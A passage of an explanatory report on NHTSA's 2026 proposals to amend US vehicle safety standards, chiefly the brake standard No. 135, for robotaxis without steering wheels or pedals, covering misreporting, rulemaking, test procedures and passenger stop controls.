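# US federal rules for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals: the proposed changes of 2026

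## What was reported in July 2026 and what the law was

Every new car sold in the United States must meet federal safety standards, some of which require equipment that only a human driver would use, such as a brake pedal. Companies that build robotaxis, which carry paying passengers without a human driver, want to leave that equipment out. Tesla's Cybercab and the robotaxi from Zoox, which Amazon owns, have no steering wheel or pedals. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes and enforces the standards, spent much of 2026 proposing amendments to suit such vehicles. Over the summer, several news outlets reported that the rules had already changed.

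No safety standard for vehicles without manual controls changed in July 2026, and none had changed by 3 December. On 26 June, NHTSA had published a proposed rule, which is a draft open to public comment that does not change anyone's legal duties. If NHTSA adopts it, vehicles that no human will ever drive will no longer need a brake pedal. Until a final rule takes effect, every manufacturer must follow the existing rules.

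### From June to December 2026

White House reviewers had cleared the draft by 13 June, according to the Chemical Facility Security News blog post *OMB Approves NHTSA FMVSS 135 ADS NPMR* (2026). NHTSA announced the proposal for automated vehicles (AVs) on 25 June in *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*. The Federal Register, the government's official daily journal, published the text the next day, and the public had until 27 July to comment.

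While that period was still running, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told CNBC on 9 July that the agency would "absolutely" consider a further change, ending steering wheel requirements for driverless cars. He argued that "it doesn't make any sense to require manual controls" in a vehicle that no human will drive. He gave no timing or details, according to *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by Claims Journal.

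Reports over the following days built on this interview. The car news site Carscoops wrote in *The Feds Might Let Robotaxis Skip The Steering Wheel* that driverless cars could lose their steering wheels for good if Morrison gets his way, and that Tesla "will reap the rewards" if the changes go through. Neither condition had been met yet. The version that spread was roughly that a rule change lets the Cybercab onto the road, with both conditions left out.

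NHTSA (2026) then extended the comment deadline on the brake proposal by 30 days, from 27 July to 26 August, at the request of the law firm Varnum. The proposal was therefore open for comment throughout July. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents the officials who run driver licensing and vehicle registration, submitted its letter, AAMVA (2026), on the last day for comments.

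On 30 July NHTSA gave Zoox an exemption, which is permission to run a limited number of vehicles that don't meet the standards. *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026), an Associated Press story by Josh Funk carried by ABC News, reported the decision and described the June proposal on brake pedals as "still pending". Its first sentence may confuse readers because it says robotaxis will lose steering wheels now and brake pedals "eventually", but the Zoox vehicle already lacks a brake pedal and mirrors too, as Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) makes clear. The exemption covers only Zoox, while the proposal, once final, would cover any maker whose vehicle fits the description.

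NHTSA changed one federal rule in this field around the end of July, but it did not change the text of any safety standard. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported on 31 July that the agency had issued an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. Under the rule, a vehicle can now qualify for an exemption even if its maker built it before the exemption took effect. This helps a company that has finished cars in storage.

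By early September Tesla had put Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas, without asking for an exemption. NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified them on Friday 4 September, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). In its announcement, NHTSA wrote that it had begun work on eight rulemakings over the past year and looked forward to finishing them "in the coming months", but that until then "existing standards remain in force".

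Morrison discussed the rules again at an NHTSA workshop on automated driving in late November. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home) reported the remarks on 3 December in *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026) (in essence, US rules for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals are about to arrive). According to this article, engineers and lawyers at the agency were working on the final versions, and Morrison hoped to issue them soon. NHTSA had by then proposed amendments to six standards, so the eight rulemakings of September presumably include drafts that the public had not yet seen. The article gave no date for the final rules and noted that the current ones apply until the amendments are final.

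### How outlets reported the proposal

Much of the confusion comes from the wording of NHTSA's June announcement. The opening paragraph carefully said that the agency had "commenced rulemaking" on a measure that "would eliminate" the brake pedal mandate. But further down, a list headed "Key Updates to FMVSS No. 135" used the present tense, "Removes requirements for hand- or foot-operated brake controls". NHTSA also called the measure its fifth update to the federal standards, although all five were proposals.

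Trade outlets repeated the list and made the change sound even closer to final. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, opens by saying that the agency "is dropping" the mandate. The next paragraph mentions that NHTSA "began rulemaking", so a reader who knew what rulemaking is could have corrected the headline, but few readers do. A week later, *Commonsense update to AV brake pedal requirements* (2026), from J. J. Keller, a publisher of compliance material for transport firms, said that NHTSA "recently removed the mandate". It also counted the agency's plan to continue developing performance requirements among the updates already "made". This is a bad error in a notice that companies read to learn what the law requires of them. *NHTSA Drops Manual Brake Pedal Mandate for Autonomous Vehicles*,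 from Basenor, a seller of Tesla accessories, says even more bluntly that the "blanket rule is now gone".

Other reports stated the facts correctly but framed them misleadingly. Richman (2026) correctly described the change as a proposal, but the article's title, *New Law Could Let Tesla Ship Cars With No Brake Pedals Installed*, refers to a law, and Congress had passed none. Richman also wrote that the public could comment until 27 July "before the DOT officially approves these changes" (the DOT is the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent), as if approval were a formality, but an agency may revise or abandon a proposal after reading the comments. Curry (2026), in *Elon Musk's Driverless Cybercab Finally Hits Public Roads*, linked Tesla's road tests in Austin to "new federal rules" that could ease deployment, although the rules were only proposed. Crowell & Moring's client note, *NHTSA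 Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, covers both the brake proposal and the withdrawal of an older one, AV STEP, a voluntary national programme for automated vehicles that NHTSA had proposed in January 2025.

The claim also broadened as it spread. On 7 July a San Diego television station ran a fact check (Rozzen, 2026, *Fact or Fiction*) of a story that the government wanted to drop the brake pedal requirement for all cars. NHTSA had not proposed this. Under the proposal, any car that a person can drive must still have a brake pedal, including a car with both a full automated system and an ordinary steering wheel.

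Accurate reports were available from the first day. Popa (2026) identified the change as a proposal in the headline, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*, and Transport Topics, carrying a Bloomberg story, wrote that NHTSA "has proposed updates". The brake standard was the same on 25 June, when the Claims Journal headline appeared, and on 30 July, when the AP wrote "still pending".

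An earlier rule was reported in a similar way. In 2022 NHTSA adopted a final rule on how vehicles without manual controls must protect their occupants in a crash. For such vehicles with forward-facing seats, it gave the seat where a driver would have sat the same protection as the front passenger seat. It kept the brake pedal requirement, which is why NHTSA had to propose removing it four years later. Teslarati, a site for followers of Tesla, treated the 2022 rule as news about controls, saying that steering wheels and brake pedals "would not be essential" in fully autonomous vehicles.

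### Safety standards and self-certification

A Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) is a regulation that sets requirements for one aspect of a vehicle and describes the tests for checking them. No. 135 covers the brakes of light vehicles, No. 102 the gear selector, No. 103 windshield defrosting, and No. 104 windshield wiping. The Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, under which the standards are issued, requires NHTSA to state each one in objective terms, meaning that a company's engineers and the government's should be able to run the same test on the same car and get the same result.

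In the United States, a carmaker certifies that its vehicle meets every standard that applies to it, "subject to oversight from the agency to confirm compliance", as NHTSA put it in September. Under this system, called self-certification, no official approves a car before it goes on sale. NHTSA checks afterwards and can test cars, demand the maker's data and, if it finds a failure, require a recall. In Europe, a public authority must approve a new type of vehicle before anyone can sell it.

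The declaration matters mainly because section 30112 of title 49 of the US Code forbids anyone to manufacture for sale, sell, import or introduce into interstate commerce a new vehicle that fails an applicable standard or lacks a certification. The phrase about interstate commerce is important for robotaxis because a company that keeps its cars and sells only rides might otherwise argue that it never sells a vehicle.

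Under self-certification, NHTSA does not have to approve a particular car. The absence of federal approval therefore does not show whether the Cybercab or any other model meets the standards in force, which is what matters. The July coverage mostly missed this point. If the maker and the agency read a standard differently, the dispute becomes public only after the maker has certified the car, and perhaps after the cars are carrying passengers.

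### From proposed rule to final rule

To change a standard, NHTSA first drafts a notice of proposed rulemaking. If the proposal is significant, the agency sends the draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews agencies' rules. Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026), a law firm's newsletter on vehicle regulation, reports that this office received one such draft from NHTSA on 6 May 2026. After clearance, the agency publishes the notice in the Federal Register and opens a docket, a public file for comments. It must consider the comments and answer the significant ones, and it may revise its text. A significant final rule goes back to the White House for review before publication. The law doesn't change until the final rule's effective date.

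The Vehicle Safety Act adds a delay for new or amended safety standards, which take effect no sooner than 180 days after NHTSA adopts them unless the agency finds good cause for another date. NHTSA could well find good cause here, since the amendments relieve manufacturers of a duty and don't require them to build anything new. Still, anyone who reads that a final rule has been issued would need to check its effective date.

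The time federal rulemaking takes varies considerably. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes a small deletion by the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which had required commercial drivers to report their traffic violations to their home state. The requirement had become redundant because states now exchange that information electronically. On 30 May 2025 the agency proposed to drop it. The final rule was published on 22 June 2026 and set to take effect on 22 July, nearly fourteen months after the proposal. NHTSA's rule on occupant protection took about two years, from a proposal in 2020 to adoption in 2022. Compared with either, the brake proposal, five months old at the start of December, was not late. In a January speech at the CES technology show in Las Vegas, Morrison had promised urgency but warned that "rulemaking takes time" (Morrison, in *CES*).

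The comments can matter because people disagree about which rules should come first. Axios' *Trump speeds rewrite of auto safety rules for the driverless era* (2026) reported that safety groups do not object to clearing out old requirements but want NHTSA to set safety benchmarks for automated driving first. Shaun Kildare of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety asked how a passenger would get out of a ride that goes wrong in a vehicle without controls. NHTSA has chosen to amend the equipment rules while it develops performance requirements separately, and the procedure does not require it to set the benchmarks first.

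### Automated driving systems and manual controls

Which vehicles the proposals cover depends partly on the term automated driving system (ADS), which means the hardware and software that together can do the whole task of driving on a sustained basis. Morrison described that task in January as all the real-time functions needed to operate a vehicle in traffic, from the start of the trip to the destination. The usual reference is J3016, a classification by the engineering body SAE International, which NHTSA cited in its March proposal on gear displays in the Federal Register (2026). J3016 has six levels, from 0 to 5, and an ADS is a system at level 3 or above. The driver assistance systems in most new cars are below level 3. They steer and brake while a human supervises and remains responsible. At level 3 a human must still be ready to take over when the system signals, but Morrison had in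 mind more capable vehicles that "you can take a nap in".

Part 571 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations defines "manually operated driving controls" as a system of controls that an occupant uses to steer the vehicle or set its speed by hand or foot, in real time and on a sustained basis. The controls must be positioned where an occupant can use them, whether or not anyone is doing so at the moment. Crowell & Moring summarize the absence of such controls as "no steering wheel, no gas pedal, and no brake pedal", which is fair for today's vehicles. But the legal definition depends on function, so a joystick that a passenger could steer with would count. A button that tells the car to pull over presumably would not, because nobody drives with it. A remote operator's console is outside the definition because the operator is not an occupant.

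NHTSA's proposed relief depends on this second term. In its summary of the brake proposal, NHTSA wrote that the amendments would distinguish between vehicles "with and without manually operated driving controls". Every existing requirement for human drivers still applies to a car that has an ADS but keeps its steering wheel, however capable the ADS is.

### Why the older standards stand in the way

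Engineers wrote most of the standards decades ago, when nobody expected a car without a driver. *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, dates No. 135 to 1995. The standard still contains the sentence "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control." A robotaxi without a brake pedal lacks equipment that the text names. It also cannot go through the tests as written, even if it stops perfectly well on an electronic command, because some tests, Morrison explained, measure braking when a certain force presses on the pedal.

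Other standards raise similar difficulties with gear displays, wipers and placards, and NHTSA took years to find them all. In 2018 it began a research programme to work out what each requirement is for and how to express it for a vehicle without a driver. The resulting four volumes cover 81 standards and their test procedures. NHTSA's *Modernizing Safety Standards for Automated Vehicles* describes the aim as "safety-neutral technical translations", meaning new wording that keeps the level of protection and drops the assumption about the driver. The last volume covers the remaining 23 standards, including the test methods for braking and electronic stability control.

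NHTSA confirmed to a trade magazine that no federal standard requires an accelerator pedal (Cannon, 2026, *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*). The common phrase "without a steering wheel or pedals" therefore covers controls whose legal status differs, and the June proposal concerned only brakes.

Existing federal standards do cover purpose-built vehicles without human controls, which is what their makers complain about, so Axios's statement on 1 July that there are "currently no regulations" for them is also misleading. However, federal law has no standard for how well an automated system drives. According to Morrison, a vehicle that meets all the applicable standards can go onto public roads with such a system, and NHTSA can order a recall if the system poses an unreasonable risk. A company therefore needs no federal permission to run its automated system in an ordinary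 car, but it faces a standard from 1995 if it removes the brake pedal.

Under the law, that second company can either build a vehicle that meets every applicable standard and certify its compliance, or obtain an exemption from NHTSA for a limited number of vehicles that do not comply.

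## The proposal to drop the brake pedal requirement

NHTSA's June proposal would let manufacturers certify vehicles that have no brake pedal, so they would no longer need to ask for an exemption because the pedal is missing. The agency would amend Standard No. 135, which covers the service brake (the one that slows and stops a moving car) and the parking brake. The notice begins on page 38593 of volume 91 of the Federal Register, and the public comments are in docket NHTSA-2026-0728.

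The standard applies to passenger cars and to other vehicles rated to weigh up to 3,500 kg fully loaded, so it covers robotaxis and small vans but not city buses or heavy trucks. NHTSA issued it on 2 February 1995 to bring US brake rules into line with international ones (NHTSA, 1999). For passenger cars, it replaced an older standard on hydraulic brakes, No. 105.

NHTSA asked for comments in the Federal Register (2019) on vehicles that only an ADS can drive and that lack "traditional manual controls", including the brake pedal. For some standards, a plain exception is enough. In *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 to Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026), for instance, NHTSA proposed excusing such vehicles from a requirement about the gear display. Changing the brake requirements takes more work, because a robotaxi still needs good brakes and NHTSA still needs a way to test them.

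### Present and proposed wording

The current rule is *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Sidley and Crowell & Moring describe the requirements NHTSA proposes instead for vehicles without manual controls.

| Subject | In force now | Proposed for vehicles without manual controls |
|---|---|---|
| Service brake | A foot control activates it | On-board systems activate it |
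| Parking brake control | A hand or foot control, independent of the service brake control | On-board systems activate it |
| Meaning of "service brake control" | No definition; in practice, the pedal | The part that turns an electronic command into mechanical braking input |
| Start of the stopping distance | Force reaches the brake control | The electronic braking command goes out |
| Input during tests | Pedal force, within set limits | An input that the manufacturer specifies |
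| Warning of brake faults | In front of the driver and in clear view | In clear view from every designated seat |
| Warning that the parking brake is on | Required | Not required |
| Type of parking brake | Friction type, with a mechanical hold | Any type with a mechanical hold (for all vehicles) |
| Hold on a slope | Five minutes on a 20% grade, in both directions | The same |
| Longest permitted stop from 100 km/h | 70 m | The same |

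The proposal would define "service brake control", a term the present standard uses throughout without defining because in 1995 everyone understood it to mean the pedal. A car must pass the braking tests "solely by use of the service brake control". An electric car may count regenerative braking, in which the motors slow the car and recharge the battery, as part of the service brake only if that control activates it automatically. In a car without a pedal, the term currently refers to nothing. NHTSA would apply it to a component such as a linear actuator, a device that pushes when it receives a signal, much as a foot pushes a pedal.

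The current standard already has rules for electronic braking, in which a wire carries the signal from the pedal to the brakes, and one of its tests lets a mechanical actuator press the pedal instead of a human driver. But it has no provision for a braking signal that doesn't start at a pedal.

Under the requirement for on-board activation, a remote operator could still tell a robotaxi to stop, provided that the vehicle can also brake on its own. The notice, as AAMVA quotes it, excludes a system in which the braking signal "can only be sent from outside the vehicle", presumably because a vehicle that relies on a radio link to brake cannot brake when the link drops. This exclusion is narrower than Ganesh Shete, a vehicle safety and compliance specialist, suggested in August when he wrote in the trade magazine Automotive Testing Technology International that remote command signals would be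 "strictly precluded".

### The warning light and the parking brake

NHTSA would rename the brake system's warning indicator a "telltale", the term its standard on controls and displays already uses for a warning light or symbol. The light must come on for problems including a large loss of brake fluid, an electrical fault in the antilock system (which keeps the wheels from locking) and a failure of the power supply to electric brakes. In a vehicle without manual controls, it would have to be visible from every seat. According to Sidley, NHTSA tentatively concluded that passengers need this information to decide whether and how to use the vehicle.

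This makes sense for someone who sees a red light before the ride begins. The light is less useful at 100 km/h, because the passenger can only respond with whatever stop command the manufacturer has provided. The requirement may also be hard to meet. The current minimum letter height of 3.2 mm suits a driver looking at a dashboard but probably not a passenger in the back row, and a single display is unlikely to be readable for everyone when passengers sit face to face.

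According to Crowell & Moring, NHTSA asked the public whether app notifications or other alerts inside the vehicle might work better. An app notification would reach the person who booked the ride but might not reach other passengers.

The proposal would also remove the requirement for a light showing that the parking brake is applied, on the grounds that the ADS itself tracks whether the brake is on. This seems reasonable, since the light mainly helps drivers who forget to release the brake.

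The change to the parking brake mechanism would also apply to ordinary cars. The parking brake must currently be a friction brake, which holds by pressing one surface against another. Sidley traces this requirement to an earlier standard, from when the parking brake also had to serve as an emergency brake. A friction brake can slow a moving car if the main (service) brakes fail, whereas a lock in the drivetrain is useful only once the car has stopped. NHTSA now considers the restriction unnecessary and would allow such locks. Nobody in a robotaxi could pull an emergency lever, and the standard separately tests whether the service brakes still work after a failure.

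The parking brake must still hold a fully loaded vehicle for five minutes on a 20% grade (a rise of one metre for every five metres of horizontal distance), facing uphill and then downhill. Gravity pulls a two-tonne vehicle down such a slope with a force roughly equal to the weight of 390 kg. The hold must also be mechanical, so that the vehicle does not roll away when the power fails. Crowell & Moring write that fully electric parking brakes would stay forbidden. Parking brakes operated by a button are usually set by an electric motor and then kept set by a mechanism. They are legal now and would remain so, since the present test procedure has a step for applying this kind of brake.

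### A brake test without a pedal

The central test in No. 135 is called "cold effectiveness". Testers first bed in the brakes with 200 moderate stops from 80 km/h. They load the car to its full rated weight and bring the brakes to between 65 and 100 °C, which is cool for a working brake. On a surface with good grip, the driver takes the car slightly above 100 km/h, lets it coast, shifts into neutral and, at 100 km/h, brakes to a stop in the shortest possible distance. No wheel may lock for more than a tenth of a second while the car is moving faster than 15 km/h. The car passes if at least one of six such stops is within 70 m. The testers later repeat the test with a lightly loaded car.

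During each stop the force on the pedal should be between 65 and 500 newtons. The current rule reads "≤65N (14.6 lbs), ≤500N (112.4 lbs)", in which the first sign is evidently reversed. NHTSA would correct this and similar errors in the temperatures. It would also remove test provisions that predate antilock brakes. These presumably include two long procedures, for cars without antilock brakes, in which testers increase the pedal force at a steady rate until the wheels lock. If these were deleted, NHTSA would not have to adapt them for a car without a pedal.

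The upper limit of 500 newtons on pedal force, about the weight of 51 kg, ensures that a driver does not need unusual leg strength to stop the car. When an actuator applies the brakes, no driver has to press a pedal, so NHTSA would replace the force limits with an input that the manufacturer specifies. Testers would send the brake system the command for full braking instead of pressing a pedal, and would measure speed and distance as they do now.

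The form of the braking command depends on the vehicle. Shete writes in Automotive Testing Technology International that it could be a target deceleration, a request to the brake module for a certain torque, or a position for the actuator that works the master cylinder, the part that turns a push into hydraulic pressure. The industry has no agreed electronic equivalent of a driver stamping on the pedal, so each manufacturer would define and document its own "maximum input". An outside laboratory would also need the company's signal dictionary, the proprietary key to the messages on the car's internal network, before it could send the command.

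The government would find it harder to check a manufacturer's work on a car without a brake pedal. Anyone with a suitable track and a force gauge can test a car that has a pedal, but testing one that brakes by a proprietary command requires the manufacturer's help. NHTSA can demand technical data from manufacturers, so the obstacle is more practical than legal. In the cold test, a company also has little reason to specify a weak input, because harder braking normally gives a shorter stop.

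The tests with hot brakes use pedal force to compare hot braking with cold braking. Brakes lose some of their grip when they get very hot, which engineers call fade. To heat them, the testers slow the car from 120 km/h to 60 km/h 15 times, braking every 45 seconds, and then immediately make two stops from 100 km/h. In the first stop, the average force on the pedal may not exceed the average in the best cold stop with a full load, and the stopping distance must correspond to at least 60% of the deceleration in that cold stop. In the second, the driver may press with up to 500 newtons. At least one of the two stops must be within 89 m.

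The comparison works only because the force applied to the brakes stays the same as they get hotter. An ADS that is set to reach a certain deceleration varies that force. If the hot brakes grip a quarter less, the controller can raise the pressure by a third, and the car slows down as before. Shete points out that the proposal does not specify whether testers should let the controller compensate or switch that function off to test the hardware alone.

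With compensation on, the test shows how the car will brake on the road. But compensation may also hide how little reserve is left until the actuator reaches its limit and the car suddenly needs more room to stop. A manufacturer could also pass the first hot stop more easily by specifying a generous input, which it has little reason to do in the cold test. NHTSA could require compensation to be off for the first stop, where the current test limits the force, and allow it for the second. Whatever NHTSA chooses, the final rule will probably need to be more precise on this point.

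### Where the stopping distance begins

For the cold test, the standard gives the longest permitted stopping distance as a formula:

S ≤ 0.10V + 0.0060V²

The stopping distance must satisfy S ≤ 0.10V + 0.0060V², where S is the distance in metres and V is the speed in km/h at which braking begins. At 100 km/h the limit is 10 + 60 = 70 m. The formula matters mainly for vehicles that cannot reach 100 km/h. For example, a shuttle with a top speed of 56 km/h is tested from 50 km/h and must stop within 5 + 15 = 20 m.

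The term 0.10V is the distance in metres that a car covers in 0.36 seconds at its initial speed, so the limit in effect allows about a third of a second for the brakes to take hold. The term 0.0060V² is the distance the car then needs to stop if it slows at a steady 6.4 metres per second squared.

Because the allowance includes so little time, it matters where the measurement of stopping distance starts. It now starts where force is first applied to the brake control. In a vehicle without a pedal, Crowell & Moring explain, it would start where the electronic braking command is sent. NHTSA considers the two starting points functionally equivalent.

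The agency could have kept the old wording and measured from when the actuator starts to push, but the result would then have excluded any delay between the command and the push. At 100 km/h a car travels 27.8 metres per second, so a delay of 0.1 seconds adds 2.8 m to the stopping distance. Suppose a robotaxi needs 68.5 m to stop from the actuator's first movement, and the actuator responds 0.1 seconds after the command. The robotaxi would meet the 70 m limit if the distance were measured from that movement, but would fail if it were measured from the command, because the total would be 71.3 m.

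NHTSA's choice is therefore the stricter one for manufacturers, and it seems right. When a driver presses a brake pedal, the linkage and power assistance also take a moment to respond, and the present definition already includes that delay.

The new starting point is less clear when a command passes through several computers on its way to the brakes. Each computer may add a small delay, so the measured distance depends on which message counts as the braking command. A difference of 0.05 seconds would change that distance by 1.4 m at 100 km/h, which could determine whether a vehicle near the limit passes. The manufacturer's documentation would have to identify the message and the point on the network at which measurement starts.

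### The danger of a pedal and the value of one

NHTSA argues that a brake pedal in a driverless vehicle could itself be dangerous. *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes*, a critical article on the car news site Jalopnik, quotes the notice on the risk of "intentional or unintentional misuse by a vehicle passenger". A passenger might rest a foot on the pedal, or a child might press it out of curiosity. The car would then brake hard in traffic, which neither the ADS nor the driver behind could foresee. A manufacturer could build a pedal that does nothing while the ADS drives, but its only purpose would be to satisfy the regulation.

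The argument is plausible, though NHTSA describes it as something that could happen. It also leaves out an advantage of pedals, which is that a driver whose power brake assistance fails can still stop the car by pressing harder. The eCFR defines a "brake power assist unit" partly by this property. A robotaxi without a pedal lacks this fallback and depends on a second electrical or hydraulic path if the first fails.

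No. 135 already contains tests for this situation, and NHTSA does not propose to relax their distance limits. With a single failure in a hydraulic circuit or in the power supply to the brakes, a car must still stop from 100 km/h within 168 m. If the antilock system fails, the limit is 85 m. A car with electrically actuated brakes must also make ten stops with its batteries nearly empty, at least two of them within 70 m. These tests are demanding for a vehicle with no driver to supply braking force. But they introduce failures one at a time, so they do not cover a robotaxi that loses both its main and its backup path at once.

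NHTSA wrote in its published summary of the proposal that the change would remove "unnecessary regulatory burdens and costs without detriment to vehicle safety", but the summary gives no figure for the savings. The parts themselves are unlikely to be the main expense. A company would save more by not having to design a cabin around controls that nobody should use, or apply for permission to leave them out. NHTSA said in its June announcement that exemptions for individual vehicles "may no longer be necessary" once all the amendments under way are complete.

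### How a passenger could order a stop

Without a brake pedal, a passenger who sees smoke, feels ill or no longer trusts the vehicle needs another way to stop it. NHTSA expects manufacturers to provide one and wrote in the notice that the method "would likely vary by manufacturer". A representative repeated this passage when Jalopnik asked about the lack of guidance. The agency added in a footnote that it "is taking no position at this time" on how a passenger should be able to order a stop or how the ADS should respond. Sidley suspects that the footnote "likely followed substantial internal discussion".

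Under the proposal as these sources describe it, however, a manufacturer could leave out any passenger control and still certify that its vehicle meets No. 135. NHTSA would then have to rely on its power to order recalls for safety defects. It usually uses that power after a problem has appeared, and it would have to argue that the missing button is a defect even though no standard requires a button.

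AVSC (2020), a best practice from the industry's Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, advised that passengers in fleets of driverless vehicles should have some way to intervene in what they perceive as an emergency. It also said there was no consensus on how to balance this against the risk of "unexpected outcomes in dynamic traffic environments".

WardsAuto's *Paving the Way for Passenger Options in Autonomous Vehicles* describes the two features that the document recommends. A passenger-initiated emergency stop lets the passenger command the vehicle to come to a controlled stop. A passenger-initiated emergency call connects the passenger to the fleet's staff, who can reroute the vehicle or have it pull over. A vehicle needs only one of the two to follow the recommendation, so a company could offer only the call, and a passenger who wanted the car to stop would have to persuade an employee.

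Even a direct stop command leaves the ADS to choose how quickly to slow down and where to stop, whereas a pedal slows the car at once, wherever it is. Leaving the choice to the ADS may be better on a motorway with a lorry close behind, but worse if the system has failed to notice a person on the road. How much weight the command should carry also depends on who gives it. Robotaxis are attractive partly because they can carry people who should not be driving, such as a drunk adult or someone who has never held a licence, and these passengers may also misjudge an emergency. A company that lets children ride alone would have to decide, for example, whether an eight-year-old can stop the car on a bridge.

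AAMVA, the association of state licensing and registration officials, made this gap a main point of its comment of 26 August. It warned that passenger controls without standardised guidelines would bring "ambiguity and inconsistency" and pose severe risks to public safety. It argued that NHTSA should establish how on-board braking and passenger stop controls will work together before amending the standard. NHTSA instead wants to remove the obstacle to certification now, watch how companies solve the problem, deal with bad solutions through its authority over defects, and write rules on the subject later as part of a standard for automated driving.

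AAMVA has the stronger argument on one point. People know where to find a brake pedal in an unfamiliar car, but they will not know where to find a stop button if each company puts it in a different place or on a phone. NHTSA could address this without settling every detail first. It could require each vehicle without manual controls to give occupants some means of ordering a stop, visible from every seat, and leave the design and the ADS's response open. It proposes to treat the brake warning light similarly.

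AAMVA also wants more than a stop button. It asks NHTSA to preserve manual braking controls for emergencies and to give them priority over other commands. But the proposal depends on its definition of a manually operated driving control, and a brake pedal that an occupant can use continuously to control the car's speed may well meet that definition, even in a car without a steering wheel. If so, a manufacturer that kept a pedal for emergencies would bring the vehicle back under the rules for human drivers, including the requirement for a warning light for the driver's seat, even if the vehicle has no such seat. A button that only sends the ADS a request to stop would not have this effect.

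### Emergency crews and disabled vehicles

The association's other main concern is for police officers and firefighters. AAMVA wrote that human controls have always allowed them to handle a vehicle at the scene of an emergency, and it sees particular danger when the vehicle is inoperable. A robotaxi that has shut down across an intersection can block an ambulance, and without manual controls nobody can get in and drive it away.

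NHTSA has itself acknowledged that driverless vehicles interfere with emergency services. In *NHTSA FMVSS 135 TTD Comments* (2026), the Transportation Trades Department of the AFL-CIO, a federation of transport unions, quotes a letter of 8 July in which Morrison described a "clear pattern" of such interference to developers. NHTSA had documented vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones.

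A brake pedal would do little to address AAMVA's concern about disabled vehicles, though. To move a stranded car, an officer needs to steer it and make it roll as well as stop it, so AAMVA's argument really supports a full set of driving controls. The mechanical hold on the parking brake, which NHTSA would keep, prevents a car without power from rolling down a hill. It would also hinder a fire crew trying to push the car aside, so the crew would need a way to release it from outside. Such a release would address the concern better than a pedal in the cabin. The proposal to remove the pedal was a natural occasion to request an external release, but AAMVA did not specifically do so.

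AAMVA supports NHTSA's rule that a signal from outside the vehicle must not be the only way to apply the brakes. It adds that anyone who controls a vehicle remotely should hold the appropriate driving credentials, wherever that person is located. NHTSA's reasoning on the external signal covers the vehicle's design but not the operator's licence, which the states regulate.

### Braking at the right moment

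No. 135 tests whether a vehicle can stop after a braking command. As Sidley point out, the notice explicitly leaves aside whether the ADS gives that command at the right time. If a robotaxi at 100 km/h recognises a stationary lorry half a second late, it travels almost 14 m further before it begins to brake, five times the distance in the 0.1-second example. The test result would not include this extra distance, because the measurement starts with the command.

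The standard has never measured human drivers' reaction times either. But a human driver normally needs a licence, and no federal test serves the same purpose for an ADS. Until separate performance requirements for ADS exist, NHTSA relies on investigations and recalls.

The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO, rejects this sequence. It asked NHTSA to withdraw the proposal and to set enforceable standards and testing requirements that automated vehicles must meet before they operate on public roads. It also endorsed a comment by one of its members, the Transport Workers Union of America. The federation argues that Morrison's letter of 8 July supports its demand, because NHTSA wrote the letter and now proposes to accommodate the same technology. The proposal does not deal directly with commercial vehicles, but the unions expect that it may set a precedent for automating them, and they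 insist that public transport will always need a human operator on board.

The letter is good evidence that automated driving systems still make serious mistakes around emergency scenes. It is weaker evidence for keeping the pedal requirement, because the failures it describes, in recognising a situation and responding to it, can happen with or without a pedal. Withdrawing the proposal also would not create the test that the unions want, since companies could keep running the same systems in cars that have a brake pedal nobody uses.

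## Gear displays, wipers, placards, lamps and the standards not yet changed

Even if a robotaxi no longer needs a brake pedal, federal rules on gear displays, windshield wipers, labels, lamps and mirrors would still apply to it. NHTSA has proposed changes to some of these rules but has not yet published anything on others. It has finished revising only the standards that protect people in a crash, and only for ordinary seating.

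### The 2022 rule on crash protection

Standards numbered in the 100s are meant to prevent crashes, and those in the 200s to protect people when one happens. NHTSA changed the 200s first, in a final rule of March 2022. When it announced the rule, NHTSA explained that these standards were based on the assumption that vehicles would have "steering wheels and other manual controls". The rule gave the former driver's seat the same protection as the front passenger's and excluded vehicles designed never to carry anyone, such as small delivery vehicles, from the occupant protection standards. It also added the definition of manually operated driving controls on which the 2026 proposals rely.

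The 2022 rule contained more than 15,000 words of new regulatory text, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*. It was long because passengers need seat belts and airbags whoever is driving, so NHTSA had to restate each protection for a different cabin. A gear display mainly helps the driver, so NHTSA can excuse a vehicle from it in one line. Sidley notes that the March 2026 proposals are also simpler than the changes NHTSA's researchers had drafted for the same standards, and suspects that the agency wanted to finish quickly.

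NHTSA put the smaller changes on the government's regulatory agenda on 4 September 2025, according to National Law Review's *NHTSA Adds Three Rulemakings That Will Impact Automated Vehicles* (2025). In NHTSA's announcement, its chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said that removing such requirements "will reduce costs and enhance safety". In the proposals on gear displays and placards, NHTSA says only that safety will not suffer, and it gives no figure for the savings.

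### Gear displays

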